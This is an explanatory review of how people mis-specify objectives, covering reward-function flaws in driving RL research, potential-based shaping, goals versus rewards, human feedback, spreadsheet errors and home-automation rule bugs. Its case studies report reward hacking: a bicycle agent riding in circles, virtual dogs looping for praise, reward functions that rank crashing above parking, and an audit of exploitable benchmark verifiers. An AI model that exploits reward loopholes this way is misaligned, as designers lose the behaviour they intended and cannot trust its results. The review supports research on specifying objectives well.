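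The same numbers support Knox and colleagues' answer. An agent can learn under a larger crash penalty as its driving improves, so a penalty low enough for a beginner is much too low for the finished policy. They argue that the reward function should express the risk people would accept on the road, whatever the agent's current skill, because that is part of the task. To get the agent moving, the designer can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or start with a small crash penalty and raise it to its full value during training. With the second method, the low penalty no longer affects which policy is best when training ends.

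This answer is plausible, but the auditors did not test it and list a demonstration as future work. Training software can also weaken a heavy penalty. Knox warns about algorithms that clip rewards, which means replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest limit. If the range is −1 to 1, a penalty of 1,000,000 for a crash becomes a penalty of 1, the same size as a reward of 1 for arriving.

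### Shaping bonuses, and the kind that cancels

Thirteen of the 19 papers rewarded behaviour that usually goes with good driving, and two more arguably did. They penalised cars for changing lanes, straying from the middle of the lane or getting close to other vehicles, and one rewarded overtaking. These rules of thumb all have exceptions. A car penalised for changing lanes, for example, has less reason to move away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. The auditors advise rewarding outcomes and leaving the agent to find out how to achieve them.

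The best-known failure of shaping comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned reward on the half of each circle that led towards the goal and lost none on the other half.

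Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) reduce the problem to a row of four positions with the goal at the end. Each step loses 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal, a step forward earns 2 and a step back still loses 1, so an agent can gain 1 point each time it goes back and forth, without limit. Subtracting 3 points for every step back fixes this, because going back and forth then loses 2 points, as it did before the designer added the bonus.

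The slides explain a theorem that Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in a paper of the same title. The theorem concerns the safe form of shaping, which the Hungry Thirsty participants couldn't use. This form adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for a move from s to s′, where Φ(s) is the potential of state s. In the example, the potentials of the four positions could be 0, 3, 6 and 9.

Over a run of n steps, from s₀ to sₙ, the additions come to

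[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

Loops and detours add nothing to the total reward, but when a run ends, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) remains, and the agent can influence it. If the potential Φ is 0 wherever a run can end, that term disappears and the ranking of all policies stays the same, including which one is best. A half-trained agent therefore also gets accurate information about which changes are improvements.

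The condition on endings explains much of what went wrong in the driving papers. Without discounting, a reward for each metre of progress has the potential-based form, with the distance covered so far as the potential. But a car in the CARLA benchmark that crashes after 500 metres keeps its 500 points, so crashing has a higher return than parking. If the potential were 0 at every ending, the car would lose those points when it crashed. It would also lose them on arrival, so the designer would have to reward arrival, the outcome that matters, separately.

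Reward functions that include an ad hoc bonus usually don't subtract it when the rewarded event is reversed. The highway reward function, for example, adds 0.5 for each vehicle that the car overtakes but subtracts nothing if that vehicle passes it again.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any added reward without the potential-based form changes the best policy in some environment. Such a reward may still be harmless in a particular environment, so the audit does not prove that all 13 shaped reward functions favour the wrong behaviour. But the auditors studied eight of the 13 closely, and only two of those eight papers acknowledged shaping. None separated the bonuses from the true objective or argued that the bonuses were safe.

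### Loopholes, missing outcomes and double counting

One of those two, the racing paper, contains the audit's only example of a loophole. The paper reports that its cars always tried to stay in the centre of the track, which the reward encouraged, and so missed the best line. Knox and colleagues suspect that trial and error had already removed the more blatant loopholes, since a designer who sees a car driving in circles will change the reward function. For subtler cases, they suggest taking a recorded drive with suspicious behaviour and editing out only that behaviour. If the original has the higher return, the reward function probably has a loophole.

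All eight research teams that described their process had tuned a weighted sum by trial and error. This risks overfitting, a risk the Hungry Thirsty study later measured. It also gives an unfair advantage to the algorithm used for tuning when a paper compares several algorithms. The auditors accept trial and error when the designer is tuning a separate shaping function, or when watching an agent has changed the designer's mind about what the task is.

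All ten of the closely studied reward functions left out at least one outcome on the auditors' list, which includes progress, time, collisions, fuel, wear, the law, passengers' experience and effects on the world outside the car. An omitted outcome doesn't affect the reward, so a function that counts only progress, for example, doesn't penalize harsh acceleration, however unpleasant it is for the passengers. Abouelazm and colleagues, whose review overlaps with the audit, list nine papers that omit comfort, and they found no reward function that adapts to the driving context.

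A reward function can include an outcome but measure it badly. A ride service that always drops passengers exactly halfway to their destinations makes the same average progress as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off, but the auditors would much rather use the second for their own commutes. A designer can also count one outcome twice. If one term penalises collisions and another penalises repair costs, both count damage to the car itself.

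Even a designer who has chosen the right outcomes still has to combine them. Abouelazm and colleagues criticise the many papers that simply add the terms, because they say this gives safety and progress equal weight. This criticism is overstated, since the size of each term already acts as a weight, but a plain sum does make those weights hard to see. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) argues for a hierarchy of objectives instead. Under a strict hierarchy with safety at the top, the best policy would be to stay parked, because every drive carries some risk. One paper in the review avoids this by setting a threshold for each objective, but somebody has to tune those thresholds by hand.

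Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money. Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death, and the US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million per statistical life. A designer could then base a crash penalty on a published figure rather than intuition, though Knox and colleagues did not build such a reward function.

### Audits outside driving

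The auditors suspect that these flaws are common in other fields, but their evidence is informal. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes a more recent audit of 1,968 tasks with hand-written verifiers from five benchmarks. It found that 16% of the tasks (about 315) were exploitable, and the verifiers were then hardened. That rate is much lower than seven in nine, but the two are hard to compare because a verifier that only passes or fails an answer has no weights to get out of proportion.

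*HERALD* (2026), which audits rewards for proving that a system has retrieved a document, recommends separating the scorer's robustness from what happens in training and from what the trained policy does. The driving audit mainly covers the scorer's robustness. It shows that seven reward functions rank a crash above a parked car, but the auditors did not retrain the agents to see how often they would crash.

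### Starting from outcomes

Knox has since turned from finding flaws to advising on how to write objectives, in a 2024 workshop paper with James MacGlashan, *How to Specify Reinforcement Learning Objectives*, and in the lecture. The lecture's method starts with the smallest set of outcomes that distinguishes success from failure. For each outcome, the designer finds a reward per step that adds up to the outcome's value for the whole trajectory. The designer then combines these rewards in a weighted sum and adjusts the weights until the resulting ranking of outcomes, including risky ones, matches their own.

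Knox illustrates this with an agent that has to cross a grid to a goal as quickly as possible. A reward of −1 per step works because the return is then minus the time taken. A reward of 1 for each step towards the goal fails for the same reason as the bicycle's first reward function. A reward of 0 for steps towards the goal and −1 for all others works, but fails if somebody moves the goal or the designer misjudges which steps lead towards it. In the lecture, Knox doesn't test whether designers who follow the method make fewer errors, and lists validated best practices as work still to be done.

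The lecture also recommends calculating how quickly a discount factor shrinks future rewards. With steps of a tenth of a second, as in many driving simulators, a factor of 0.99 reduces a reward to a tenth of its value after 23 seconds, and a factor of 0.9 does so after 2.2 seconds. The town paper with turn commands used 0.9, so a collision 36 metres ahead of a car travelling at 60 km/h counts for only a tenth of its penalty. Knox advises against discounting in the objective when a task has a natural end, even if the learning algorithm needs its own discount factor.

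## Do people without training make the same mistakes, and are goals easier to write than rewards?

Knox's advice to start from outcomes suggests a simpler kind of objective for beginners, a goal that lists what should be true at the end without using numbers. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, expected people without AI expertise to write such goals more accurately than rewards, but in their main study, 18% of the goals were correct, compared with 47% of the rewards.

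### The same behaviour as a goal and as a reward

Participants watched a video of a robot and wrote an objective that would lead to the behaviour they had seen. The three tasks involved a robot carrying a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks, and a self-driving car that had to charge its battery and carry a passenger. Each task had six or seven statements that could be true or false, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase", and four or five actions, including one that ended the task.

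To write a goal, participants picked the facts that had to be true at the end. A planning program can then search for the shortest sequence of actions that makes them all true. To write a reward, participants filled in a grid with a score for each pair of fact and action. In one example from the instructions, the robot earned 50 points for ending the task while holding the suitcase. If several facts were true at once, their scores were added. The researchers checked the rewards with value iteration, the method used in the Hungry Thirsty study, and counted a reward as correct if it led to the behaviour in the video.

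| Study | People | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main study, three tasks | 15 | 8 of 45 (18%) | 21 of 45 (47%) |
| Videos that showed facts becoming false | 5 | 11 of 15 (73%) | 10 of 15 (67%) |
| Suitcase task only, scores for facts without actions | 15 | 10 of 15 (67%) | 10 of 15 (67%) |

The most common error in the goals was to include a fact that was true only partway through the task. The robot in the video picks up the suitcase, carries it and puts it down, and participants listed "the robot is holding the suitcase" among the facts to achieve. No plan can reach that goal, because the robot can't be holding a suitcase that it has put down. Participants had described what the robot did instead of the state it should end in.

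In a follow-up with only five people, Rani and colleagues added animations that showed when a fact stopped being true, and 73% of the goals were correct. This suggests that many participants in the main study had lost track of the facts, and that fewer had misunderstood what a goal is.

The other follow-up removed the actions from the reward grid, and people then did equally well at writing goals and rewards. The paper concludes that the actions had helped people write rewards. That is doubtful, since people wrote correct rewards more often without the actions (67%) than with them (47%). The follow-up used only the suitcase task, which may have been easier than the other two.

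The scoring in the main study also favoured rewards a little. Four of the 21 rewards counted as correct made some other behaviour equally good, whereas a goal that left out a necessary fact was counted as wrong. If those four are counted as wrong too, 38% of the rewards were correct, still about twice the figure for goals. The study had only 15 participants, too few to establish that rewards are easier to get right, but its results don't support the common assumption that goals are easier.

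Ayalew, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling End Users to Program Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*, found the same error in a much larger sample. They randomly assigned 409 people to one of four ways of programming a simulated household robot. When people wrote only goals, 60% of their programs were correct, compared with 72% for step-by-step instructions. Of the 50 people who submitted wrong goal-only programs, 17 had listed every step as a goal. They worked from a description of the task, so people can make this error without having just watched a robot do it. Another ten wrote a goal that made sense to them but didn't account for the robot sensing only the room it was in. The study doesn't compare goals with numerical rewards, because its designers worried that numbers would overwhelm people and offered three priority levels instead.

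### Too much in the objective, or too little?

Rani and colleagues had predicted that people would leave things out more often than they put in too much. They found the opposite. An overspecified objective leads to the right behaviour but contains more than it needs. In the main study, six of the eight correct goals and 16 of the 21 correct rewards were overspecified. Three quarters of the wrong goals contained facts that didn't belong. The paper gives 0.027% as the share that left facts out, presumably a misprint for 2.7%, or one goal in 37. (A label in its results table instead attributes all the wrong answers to missing items, which doesn't fit the text.)

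The interface probably encouraged people to add too much, since it displayed every available fact. The driving researchers had no such list, and all ten reward functions Knox and colleagues studied closely left out an outcome that matters. Ayalew and colleagues also asked one group to assemble both the goals and the states and actions the robot should consider. Only 51% of that group's programs were correct, and 26 of the 53 people with wrong programs had omitted states or actions the robot needed.

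### Ease and accuracy

Participants in the main study by Rani and colleagues strongly preferred goals to rewards. Thirteen of the 15 found goals easier to specify, and 11 found them more intuitive. They took an average of 149 seconds to write a reward and 82 to write a goal. On a scale from 0 to 20, they rated the mental demand at 12.7 for rewards and 9.4 for goals. They also rated their own performance at 10.2 for rewards and 14.2 for goals, so they seem to have thought they did better with goals. But 82% of their goals were wrong, which suggests that a writer's confidence is a poor check on whether an objective is correct.

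Reading an objective was much easier than writing one. Another 15 people saw a finished goal or reward and chose which of three videos matched it. They were right 93% of the time for goals and 91% for rewards, compared with 33% for guessing. Workload and time were similar for both. The format made the task easier, because participants only had to recognise the right behaviour among three and didn't have to think of bad behaviours that the reward might allow.

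### Why this doesn't contradict the experts' failures

The same share of experts in the Hungry Thirsty study, 47%, wrote reward functions that worked in the hardest layouts, but they had a harder task than the beginners. Each expert's reward function had to work in 12 layouts, with thirst returning at random, and the experts had to work out for themselves how a good agent would behave. The beginners had a video of the behaviour, and their robots' actions always had the same effects. The easiest layouts, where 83% of the experts succeeded, are a closer comparison.

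The robots in the beginners' tasks also couldn't get stuck in loops, so a participant who gave points for each step in the video could still write a correct reward. A participant who listed the same steps as a goal made the goal impossible. Because of the task design, the same habit caused errors only in goals. Hungry Thirsty did allow loops, and experts who judged states one at a time often failed there. Rani and colleagues acknowledge these limits and call their findings preliminary.

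Their paper also gives a recipe for turning a correct goal into a reward. The writer gives every fact in the goal the same positive score, which the robot gets when it ends the task, and gives everything else zero. Discounting is meant to make the robot finish in as few steps as possible, but because the scores are added up, the robot also gets a reward for ending a half-finished task. Suppose a goal has two facts worth 50 points each, and one is already true at the start. Quitting immediately gets 50 points, while finishing after n steps gets 100γⁿ, where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.9, quitting is better if the task takes seven steps or more. The recipe is safe only if γ is close enough to 1 or the robot gets nothing until every fact is true.

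### Praise for each good step

Untrained people can also create an objective without writing it down, by watching an agent and pressing a button for praise or criticism. Some systems use these signals as the reward, and others train a model to predict the signals and use its predictions as the reward.

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) asked people to teach virtual dogs to walk along a path to a house without entering the garden. The route took four steps on a grid of nine tiles. In the first experiment, each participant saw 24 single moves, each by a different dog, and responded to each move on a scale from −1 (a mild shock) through −0.5 (scolding), 0 (nothing) and 0.5 (praise) to 1 (treats).

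Consider an owner who praises each step towards the house, gives treats for entering it, and does nothing when the dog steps back. A dog on the last tile before the house can enter and earn 1, which ends the run. Or it can step back for 0, step forward for 0.5, and repeat. The return from going back and forth forever is

0.5γ + 0.5γ³ + 0.5γ⁵ + … = 0.5γ / (1 − γ²),

which is about 2.4 at γ = 0.9. A dog that maximises reward therefore never enters the house. Scolding every step back would fix this, because each round trip would then lose slightly more than it gained. But 16 of the 39 participants tended to reward any step onto a path tile, whichever way the dog was going. With praise in both directions, the return is 0.5/(1 − γ), or 5 at γ = 0.9.

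Of the 39 participants, 36 gave feedback that contained at least one such loop. For loops through the garden, which mixed scolding and praise, the researchers asked each participant whether a dog would prefer a given mixture to nothing at all. They counted one of these loops only if that person's answers made it worthwhile for the dog, so they didn't have to assume that the numbers on the scale were accurate.

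People might have stopped creating these loops once they saw a dog exploit them. To test this, Ho and colleagues ran three experiments with 180 participants each, in which people trained a virtual dog or child over ten simulated days. Some learners maximised reward, while others treated praise and criticism as evidence about which actions the teacher considered correct. Both kinds learned to stay on the path, but participants had much more success getting the second kind to finish the task. The reward-maximising learners tended to walk back and forth collecting praise, and their teachers did not reduce praise for intermediate steps any more than the other teachers did.

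Ho and colleagues conclude that people use reward to communicate, so praise means "that was the right move" and isn't a quantity to be maximised. The persistence of the loops fits this explanation, but it would also fit a simpler one, that people don't add up rewards over time. The Hungry Thirsty experts knew that their agents maximised return, and many still wrote functions that rewarded the agent for staying at the water. In either case, the feedback was accurate as a judgement of single steps. In simulations, a teacher who gave a reward only for reaching the house, and punished entering the garden or walking backwards, taught every kind of learner.

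### Encouragement, hints and short-sighted learners

An earlier study had found people using reward for several purposes at once. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to teach a simulated kitchen robot to bake a cake. Participants could send any reward from −1 to 1 and attach it to a particular object. The instructions described these messages as feedback, but 15 of the 18 at least sometimes rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf. An empty bowl or tray on the shelf was not progress in the recipe, so they were probably telling the robot what to pick up next. The learning algorithm could not use these hints and treated them as approval of the current state.

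On average, 69.8% of the rewards were positive. Most participants favoured positive rewards even in the first quarter of training, before the robot was doing well. Some said in interviews that they thought the robot would learn better from encouragement. Many adapted by no longer attaching rewards to objects when this made no difference. Participants also gave more feedback as training went on, apparently because they could see that it was helping. All but one succeeded in teaching the task.

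The robot's discount factor of 0.75 may have helped. For the dog whose owner ignores backward steps, going back and forth returns only 0.86 at γ = 0.75, less than the 1 for entering the house, so the dog goes in. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2015) noticed that nearly all earlier systems trained by people had used unusually low discount factors. They explain that this works because mostly positive feedback creates what they call "positive circuits", and an agent that gives little weight to future reward gains less by repeating them. If the owner praises steps in both directions, though, 0.75 is still too high, because the dog earns 2 by staying outside.

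At γ = 0, the agent takes the action it expects the person to rate highest at that moment. This suits people who judge one step at a time, but the trainer has to convey the right action in every situation because the agent can't plan towards a distant goal. Knox and Stone also tried removing the end of the task, so that an agent that reaches the goal starts again and doesn't lose future reward. In several of their user studies, this let agents with high discount factors learn well from human reward. It worked less well when the algorithm concentrated its updates on states near the agent, and problems again arose when feedback was mostly positive.

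### Feedback from people with false beliefs

A person can also give misleading feedback because they are wrong about the environment. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested this in a randomised trial with 211 people, mostly students at one university. Participants helped an elf plan a route to a cookie across a grid with holes in it. The researchers first showed everyone pictures of two settings, one with dry grass and one with ice and snow, then randomly assigned each person to one. Later they told a random half of the participants that the ground was stable, and the rest that it was slippery and sloped towards the holes. The aim was always to reach the cookie without falling.

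Participants rated how likely the elf was to slip on a route beside the holes. They then gave feedback by choosing between two routes, dragging a route into a new shape, and placing obstacles to stop the elf and make it replan. The researchers scored the feedback by how closely the resulting routes matched the best route for slippery ground rather than the best route for stable ground.

People who had read that the ground was slippery favoured the more cautious routes. Averaged over the two kinds of picture, about 0.46 standard deviations of this shift (95% interval 0.28 to 0.65) came through a change in how likely they rated slipping to be. The researchers found no sign that the effect depended on the type of feedback, so asking for corrections instead of preferences wouldn't remove it. The estimate of belief's share of the shift is less certain than the overall effect, because the researchers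 randomised the text but only measured the belief. The text also affected feedback in ways the ratings didn't capture, perhaps because some participants followed what they took to be a hint.

Nobody saw the elf move, so the ground was never stable or slippery, but in either case one group would have been giving feedback based on a false belief. Most methods that learn a reward from feedback assume the person knows how the environment works. If somebody avoids a safe shortcut because they think it is dangerous, such a method may infer that they prefer long routes. Shaheen and colleagues did not train a system on the feedback, so they did not measure how large this error would be. They add that watching the agent may not correct the belief, since a cautious person can stop the agent before it tries the shortcut.

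A written reward based on outcomes is less exposed to this problem. The researchers computed the best routes using a reward of −1 for each step, 10 for the cookie and −100 for a hole. Even if the person who wrote those numbers were completely wrong about how slippery the ice was, an agent trained on the real ground would learn this and choose its route accordingly. The false belief would matter again if the writer adjusted the numbers until the agent took the route they expected.

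## How do people go wrong with spreadsheets and home-automation rules?

Researchers have been counting errors in spreadsheets since the 1980s, while studies of beginners writing goals and rewards are recent and few. A spreadsheet formula is a specification, and most people who write them are not programmers. Because no system is trained on the formula, spreadsheet research measures how often people write something other than what they meant, separately from what an optimiser would do with the mistake.

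### Error rates in the laboratory and in company files

*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) pools 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people, working alone, built spreadsheets. On average, 3.9% of cells contained an error. By comparison, large industrial inspections found errors in 1.9% to 3.7% of lines of code written by professional programmers.

A small error rate per cell becomes a large one per sheet, because results depend on chains of formulas. If a share p of the distinct formulas is wrong, a sheet with n of them has at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, as *Correctness is not enough* (2008) points out. At p = 3.9%, the probability is 63% for 25 formulas and 98% for 100. This calculation assumes that errors occur independently. Errors caused by a misconception tend to come in groups, which would leave more sheets free of error than the calculation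 predicts. In a set of experiments listed by Panko, the sheets were small and 51% of them contained errors, according to *Teaching spreadsheet development using peer audit and self-audit methods for reducing error* (2008).

Panko lists 85 working spreadsheets that inspectors, mostly from commercial auditing firms, examined for several days each, and 94% contained errors. The share found to have errors depends heavily on how carefully the auditors look. *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) covers seven audits that together found errors in only 24% of 367 spreadsheets, but the most recent audits, which generally used better methods, found errors in at least 86%.

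Error rates per cell also depend on how auditors count. Panko and a colleague, Halverson, proposed counting an error once, in the cell where it starts, even if the writer has copied it down a column. *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009) describes an audit of 50 working spreadsheets in which each error occurrence affected about ten cells on average, so counting every affected cell could multiply the rate by about ten.

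Most of these errors don't lead to disaster. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) reports that errors large enough to affect a decision are very common, but that "show stopper" errors occur in only about 5% of spreadsheets.

In one of Panko's experiments, 45% of the errors were errors of logic, 23% were mechanical (typing errors or pointing to the wrong cell) and 31% were omissions. In another, which asked participants to work out the cost of building a wall, 53% were omissions. Crews of two were to work three eight-hour days, or 2 × 3 × 8 = 48 hours of labour. Many participants forgot one of the three numbers, and anyone who forgot the size of the crew halved the labour cost. Panko classes these errors as lapses and blames the instructions for putting too much into one sentence. Practice didn't seem to help much, since business students with at least 250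 hours of spreadsheet experience had error rates that were not significantly different from those of students with little or none.

### What checking catches

In nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants in total, people who inspected a spreadsheet found 60% of the errors on average. In a comparison by Panko, individuals found 63% of the errors and teams of three found 83%. If each member had an independent 63% chance of noticing any given error, a team of three would find 95% of them (1 − 0.37³). The shortfall suggests that some errors are hard for nearly everybody to find. An experiment by Anderson, in which experienced developers inspected a spreadsheet with 14 planted errors, supports this. Half of the errors were each found by fewer than 40% of the developers, and three were each found by fewer than 10%. Auditing software did worse than the developers, catching 27% of the planted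 errors.

At these rates, one round of inspection often leaves errors in a spreadsheet. Suppose a sheet has 100 formulas and an error rate of 3.9%, and inspectors correctly fix every error they find. The sheet still has a 77% chance of containing an error after one average inspector checks it, and a 49% chance after a team of three does.

People who write spreadsheets don't expect this. Panko reports that every study that examined their confidence found them overconfident. In one unpublished study, developers said they couldn't see how their sheet could contain an error when they had spent "so much time" testing it. Panko argues that people remember the errors they fix but can't know how many they missed, so each repair makes them more confident. Closing a loophole in a reward function can make its designer overconfident in the same way.

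### A rule that never closes the window

Many homes have lights, locks and blinds that run on rules of the form "if this, then that". Researchers call this trigger-action programming, and the best-known service for it is IFTTT. The trigger can be an event, which happens at a moment ("it starts raining"), or a state, which lasts ("it is raining"). People confuse the two because the word "if" fits both.

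Suppose somebody writes the rule "if it rains, close the window" and switches it on after the rain has begun. A rule with an event trigger acts only when rain starts, so it would miss this rain. A rule with a state trigger acts whenever the system checks and finds that it is raining.

| Time | What happens | Event trigger | State trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Rain starts; the window is open | Rule not yet on | Rule not yet on |
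| 14:10 | The owner switches the rule on | Does nothing | Closes the window |
| 15:00 | A visitor wants fresh air and makes sure the window is open | Does nothing | Closes the window again |
| 16:00 | Rain stops | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| 09:00 next day | Rain starts; the window is open | Closes the window | Closes the window |

With the event trigger, the room gets wet for almost two hours even though the rule is working as written. To keep the window shut in the rain, the owner needs a second rule for windows that open while it is raining, and has to close the window by hand when switching the rules on. *Automatic Trigger Generation for Rule-based Smart Homes*, by Nandi and Ernst, describes a tool that uses a rule's action to work out which triggers the rule needs. They tested it on 96 rules written by users of a home-automation platform.

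With a state trigger, a system that repeatedly checks its rules will repeat the action for as long as the state lasts. This is harmless for a rule about a window, but a rule that orders a pizza whenever the user is within a mile of a pizza shop would keep ordering pizzas.

Huang and Cakmak ran two user studies on this distinction in *Supporting mental model accuracy in trigger-action programming* (2015). People interpreted the same rules inconsistently and made errors when they wrote rules for a given behaviour. Huang and Cakmak also distinguish between actions that are over at once, actions that take a while and then end, and actions that leave a lasting change. A person who writes "if it is dark, turn on the light" may expect the light to go off again in the morning, but nothing in the rule turns it off.

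Brackenbury and colleagues (2019), in *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming*, catalogued ten classes of bug involving timing, the order in which things happen and wrong expectations of the system. They then showed 153 people finished rules, half of which contained a bug, and asked what each rule would do. For most of the ten classes, people found it harder to predict the behaviour when the bug was present, which makes such bugs difficult to catch by reading.

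Better wording helps somewhat. Zancanaro, Gallitto and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Mental Models in IoT End-User Development*, gave six scenarios to 30 students without programming experience. When events and states both began with "if", 64% of answers about what the rules would do were correct. When events began with "when" and states with "while", 79% were correct. In both versions, a tutorial explained the difference between events and states and colours marked it, so people at home may do worse than 64%. The students' confidence was about 4 out of 5 with either wording, so it gave them little warning of their errors.

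Half of the students also read an explanation that the system checks its rules repeatedly. With the "if" wording, seven of the 15 students who read it answered correctly about a faulty set of rules, compared with two of the 15 who didn't. Across all the scenarios, the explanation made no statistically significant difference.

### How people look for the fault

People tend to test an idea on cases where they expect it to hold, which psychologists call a positive test strategy. In a puzzle devised by Peter Wason, people learn that 2, 4, 6 obeys a hidden rule, and they propose other triples to discover it. Somebody who suspects "even numbers in steps of two" is likely to try 8, 10, 12. Every triple chosen this way will fit, because the hidden rule is only that the numbers increase. A triple that the person expects to fail, such as 1, 2, 3, would expose the error. Similarly, an owner who tests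 the window rule by waiting for a shower will see it work, but opening the window when it is already raining would reveal the error.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs*, studied how people try to fix rules they know are faulty. Thirty participants each worked on five faulty sets of rules in a simulated house. Ten of them had only an ordinary rule editor. In four of the five tasks, at most two of those ten found a complete repair. Five did in the easiest task, which only required changing a time.

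In 21 of these 50 unaided sessions, participants misunderstood how the parts of a rule work together, often by mistaking an event for a state or the reverse, and all 21 sessions ended in failure. One participant added "while the clock is 10pm" to a rule, believing this would also trigger it at 10pm, but the condition stopped the rule from acting at almost any other time.

Participants also patched symptoms rather than fixing the faulty rule. In one task, a rule that opened a blind whenever the room became dark sometimes opened it at night. The fix was to add a condition that stopped the rule from running when it was dark outside. Some participants instead added a second rule that closed the blind at 10pm. That rule runs only at that time, so if the room becomes dark at 11pm, the original rule opens the blind again.

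Programming experience helped a little overall, but it also created an obstacle. Seven of the ten participants gave up on a garage-door task because they wanted a loop to keep checking a sensor, and the rule language has no such loop. Six of the seven had programmed before. One rule that triggers when the sensor stops detecting anything would have been enough.

### Aids that start from the behaviour

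Several tools spare the user from guessing at the cause. With a "why" debugger, the user points to something the program did or failed to do and asks why, and the tool works backwards to the causes. For the window, the answer to "why didn't it close?" would be that the rain started at 14:00, before the owner switched the rule on.

Ko and Myers (2009) tested such a tool, the Whyline, on two real bug reports from an open-source Java program. Its users succeeded about three times as often and about twice as fast as a comparison group with a conventional debugger. An earlier version, for a simple language used to build animated worlds, cut debugging time by a factor of eight in a laboratory study, according to *Extracting and Answering Why and Why Not Questions about Java Program* (2010). A version for ordinary applications, which answers questions about recent commands, let people complete 30%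 more tasks and work 20% faster. The gain was smaller, but these users are more like the people who write spreadsheets and home-automation rules.

Spreadsheet researchers have tried displays in which the user marks values as right or wrong, and colours show how thoroughly those marks have tested each formula. Ruthruff, Burnett and Rothermel (2005), in *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization for End-User Programmers*, also studied pointing the user to the likely location of the fault. This approach depends on the user recognising wrong values. If they mark a wrong value as right, the display will direct attention away from the faulty formula.

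*Empowering End Users in Debugging Trigger-Action Rules* (Corno, De Russis and Monge Roffarello, 2019) presents a tool that simulates home-automation rules step by step and flags possible conflicts. In an exploratory study, the tool helped 15 people identify and understand problems. But a warning is only useful if the owner cares about the problem. For *Towards Usable Security Analysis Tools for Trigger-Action Programming*, McCall, Zeng and colleagues surveyed 447 people and found that they didn't necessarily object to the patterns such tools flag. When asked to write a policy for the house, more than 90% wrote a suitable one in some scenarios, and nobody did in others.

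The other 20 participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues had a program that proposed repairs. Ten of them marked on a timeline when a device had done the wrong thing. For the other ten, the program inferred this from their manual corrections, such as closing a blind that had just opened by itself. Marking the timeline led to significantly better repairs in three of the five tasks, but it raised the average time from about five minutes to eleven. Inference from corrections significantly improved repairs in only one task. It did little in two others, where the occupants were asleep or away when the fault occurred and so corrected nothing.

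The proposals helped people succeed despite their misunderstandings but didn't remove them. Participants who misunderstood the parts of a rule still succeeded in 26 of 43 sessions with proposals, compared with none of 21 without help. However, participants rejected every correct proposal in ten of the 100 sessions with proposals. They also misread rules much more often, in 46 of the 100 compared with one of the 50 unaided sessions, perhaps because they had not written the rules themselves. The same could happen to a designer who reviews a reward function written by a language model.

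### Comparing what two sets of rules do

Someone who has edited a set of rules needs to know how the edit changed the rules' behaviour, but software usually highlights the words that differ. A small change in wording can change behaviour a lot, and a large one may not change it at all. *Understanding Trigger-Action Programs Through Novel Visualizations of Program Differences* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a front door should stay locked whenever its owner, Alice, is asleep or it is night. Two sets of rules both lock the door when Alice falls asleep and when night begins, but they differ in what happens if somebody then unlocks it. Set A locks it again only if Alice is asleep *and* it is night, while set B does so if either is true. Set A therefore leaves the door unlocked if somebody unlocks it while Alice is asleep during the day or awake at night.

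To find such cases, the program lists every combination of relevant states that can occur under both sets of rules. For each combination, it goes through every event that could happen next and keeps the cases where the two sets give different results. With seven yes-or-no facts about the house, there are at most 2⁷ = 128 combinations, so the search takes seconds.

Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 107 people to one of five displays. One showed only the rules, and another highlighted differences in their wording. Two showed the situations in which the rules' outcomes differ, one as flowcharts and the other as questions about which outcome the person wanted. The last listed general guarantees, such as "the door will always be locked when Alice is asleep". Each person completed six tasks in which they chose the rules that met a stated goal.

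The plain list of rules worked well for short programs, but for long ones, people who saw displays of behaviour generally made significantly more correct choices and took no longer. No display was best for every task. The flowcharts helped less when there were 27 sets of rules to compare or when the sets differed in many situations. In one task, the list of guarantees was empty because none applied, and a few participants took this to mean that the programs were identical. The experiment doesn't show that such displays help people write better rules, because all the participants chose among finished programs and over half had some technical background.

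How the display fits into people's work also seems to matter. Zhang and colleagues also offered a view of what each proposed repair would have done in the past, but participants opened it in only nine of 100 sessions. That view was optional and showed everything the devices would have done, whereas Zhao and colleagues put only the differences in front of people.

### From rules to rewards

Confusing events with states should matter at least as much in a reward function. A reward for reaching a place is given once, but a reward for being there is given at every step, which is why staying at the water earned reward in Hungry Thirsty. Rewarding an event instead of a state does not always fix this, since the boat in the race could repeat the rewarded event by circling.

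People's checking habits probably carry over too, because they come from the person, not the notation. If people got 3.9% of rubric criteria wrong, as they do with spreadsheet cells, a rubric with 20 criteria would have a 55% chance of containing an error. The true rate for rubrics could be quite different, but a writer could trust a single read-through only if it were far lower.

Patching home-automation rules works differently from patching a reward function. A rule that closes a blind doesn't cancel a rule that opens it, because the two rules act at different times. But rewards are added together, so a penalty for undoing a step can cancel the bonus for taking it.

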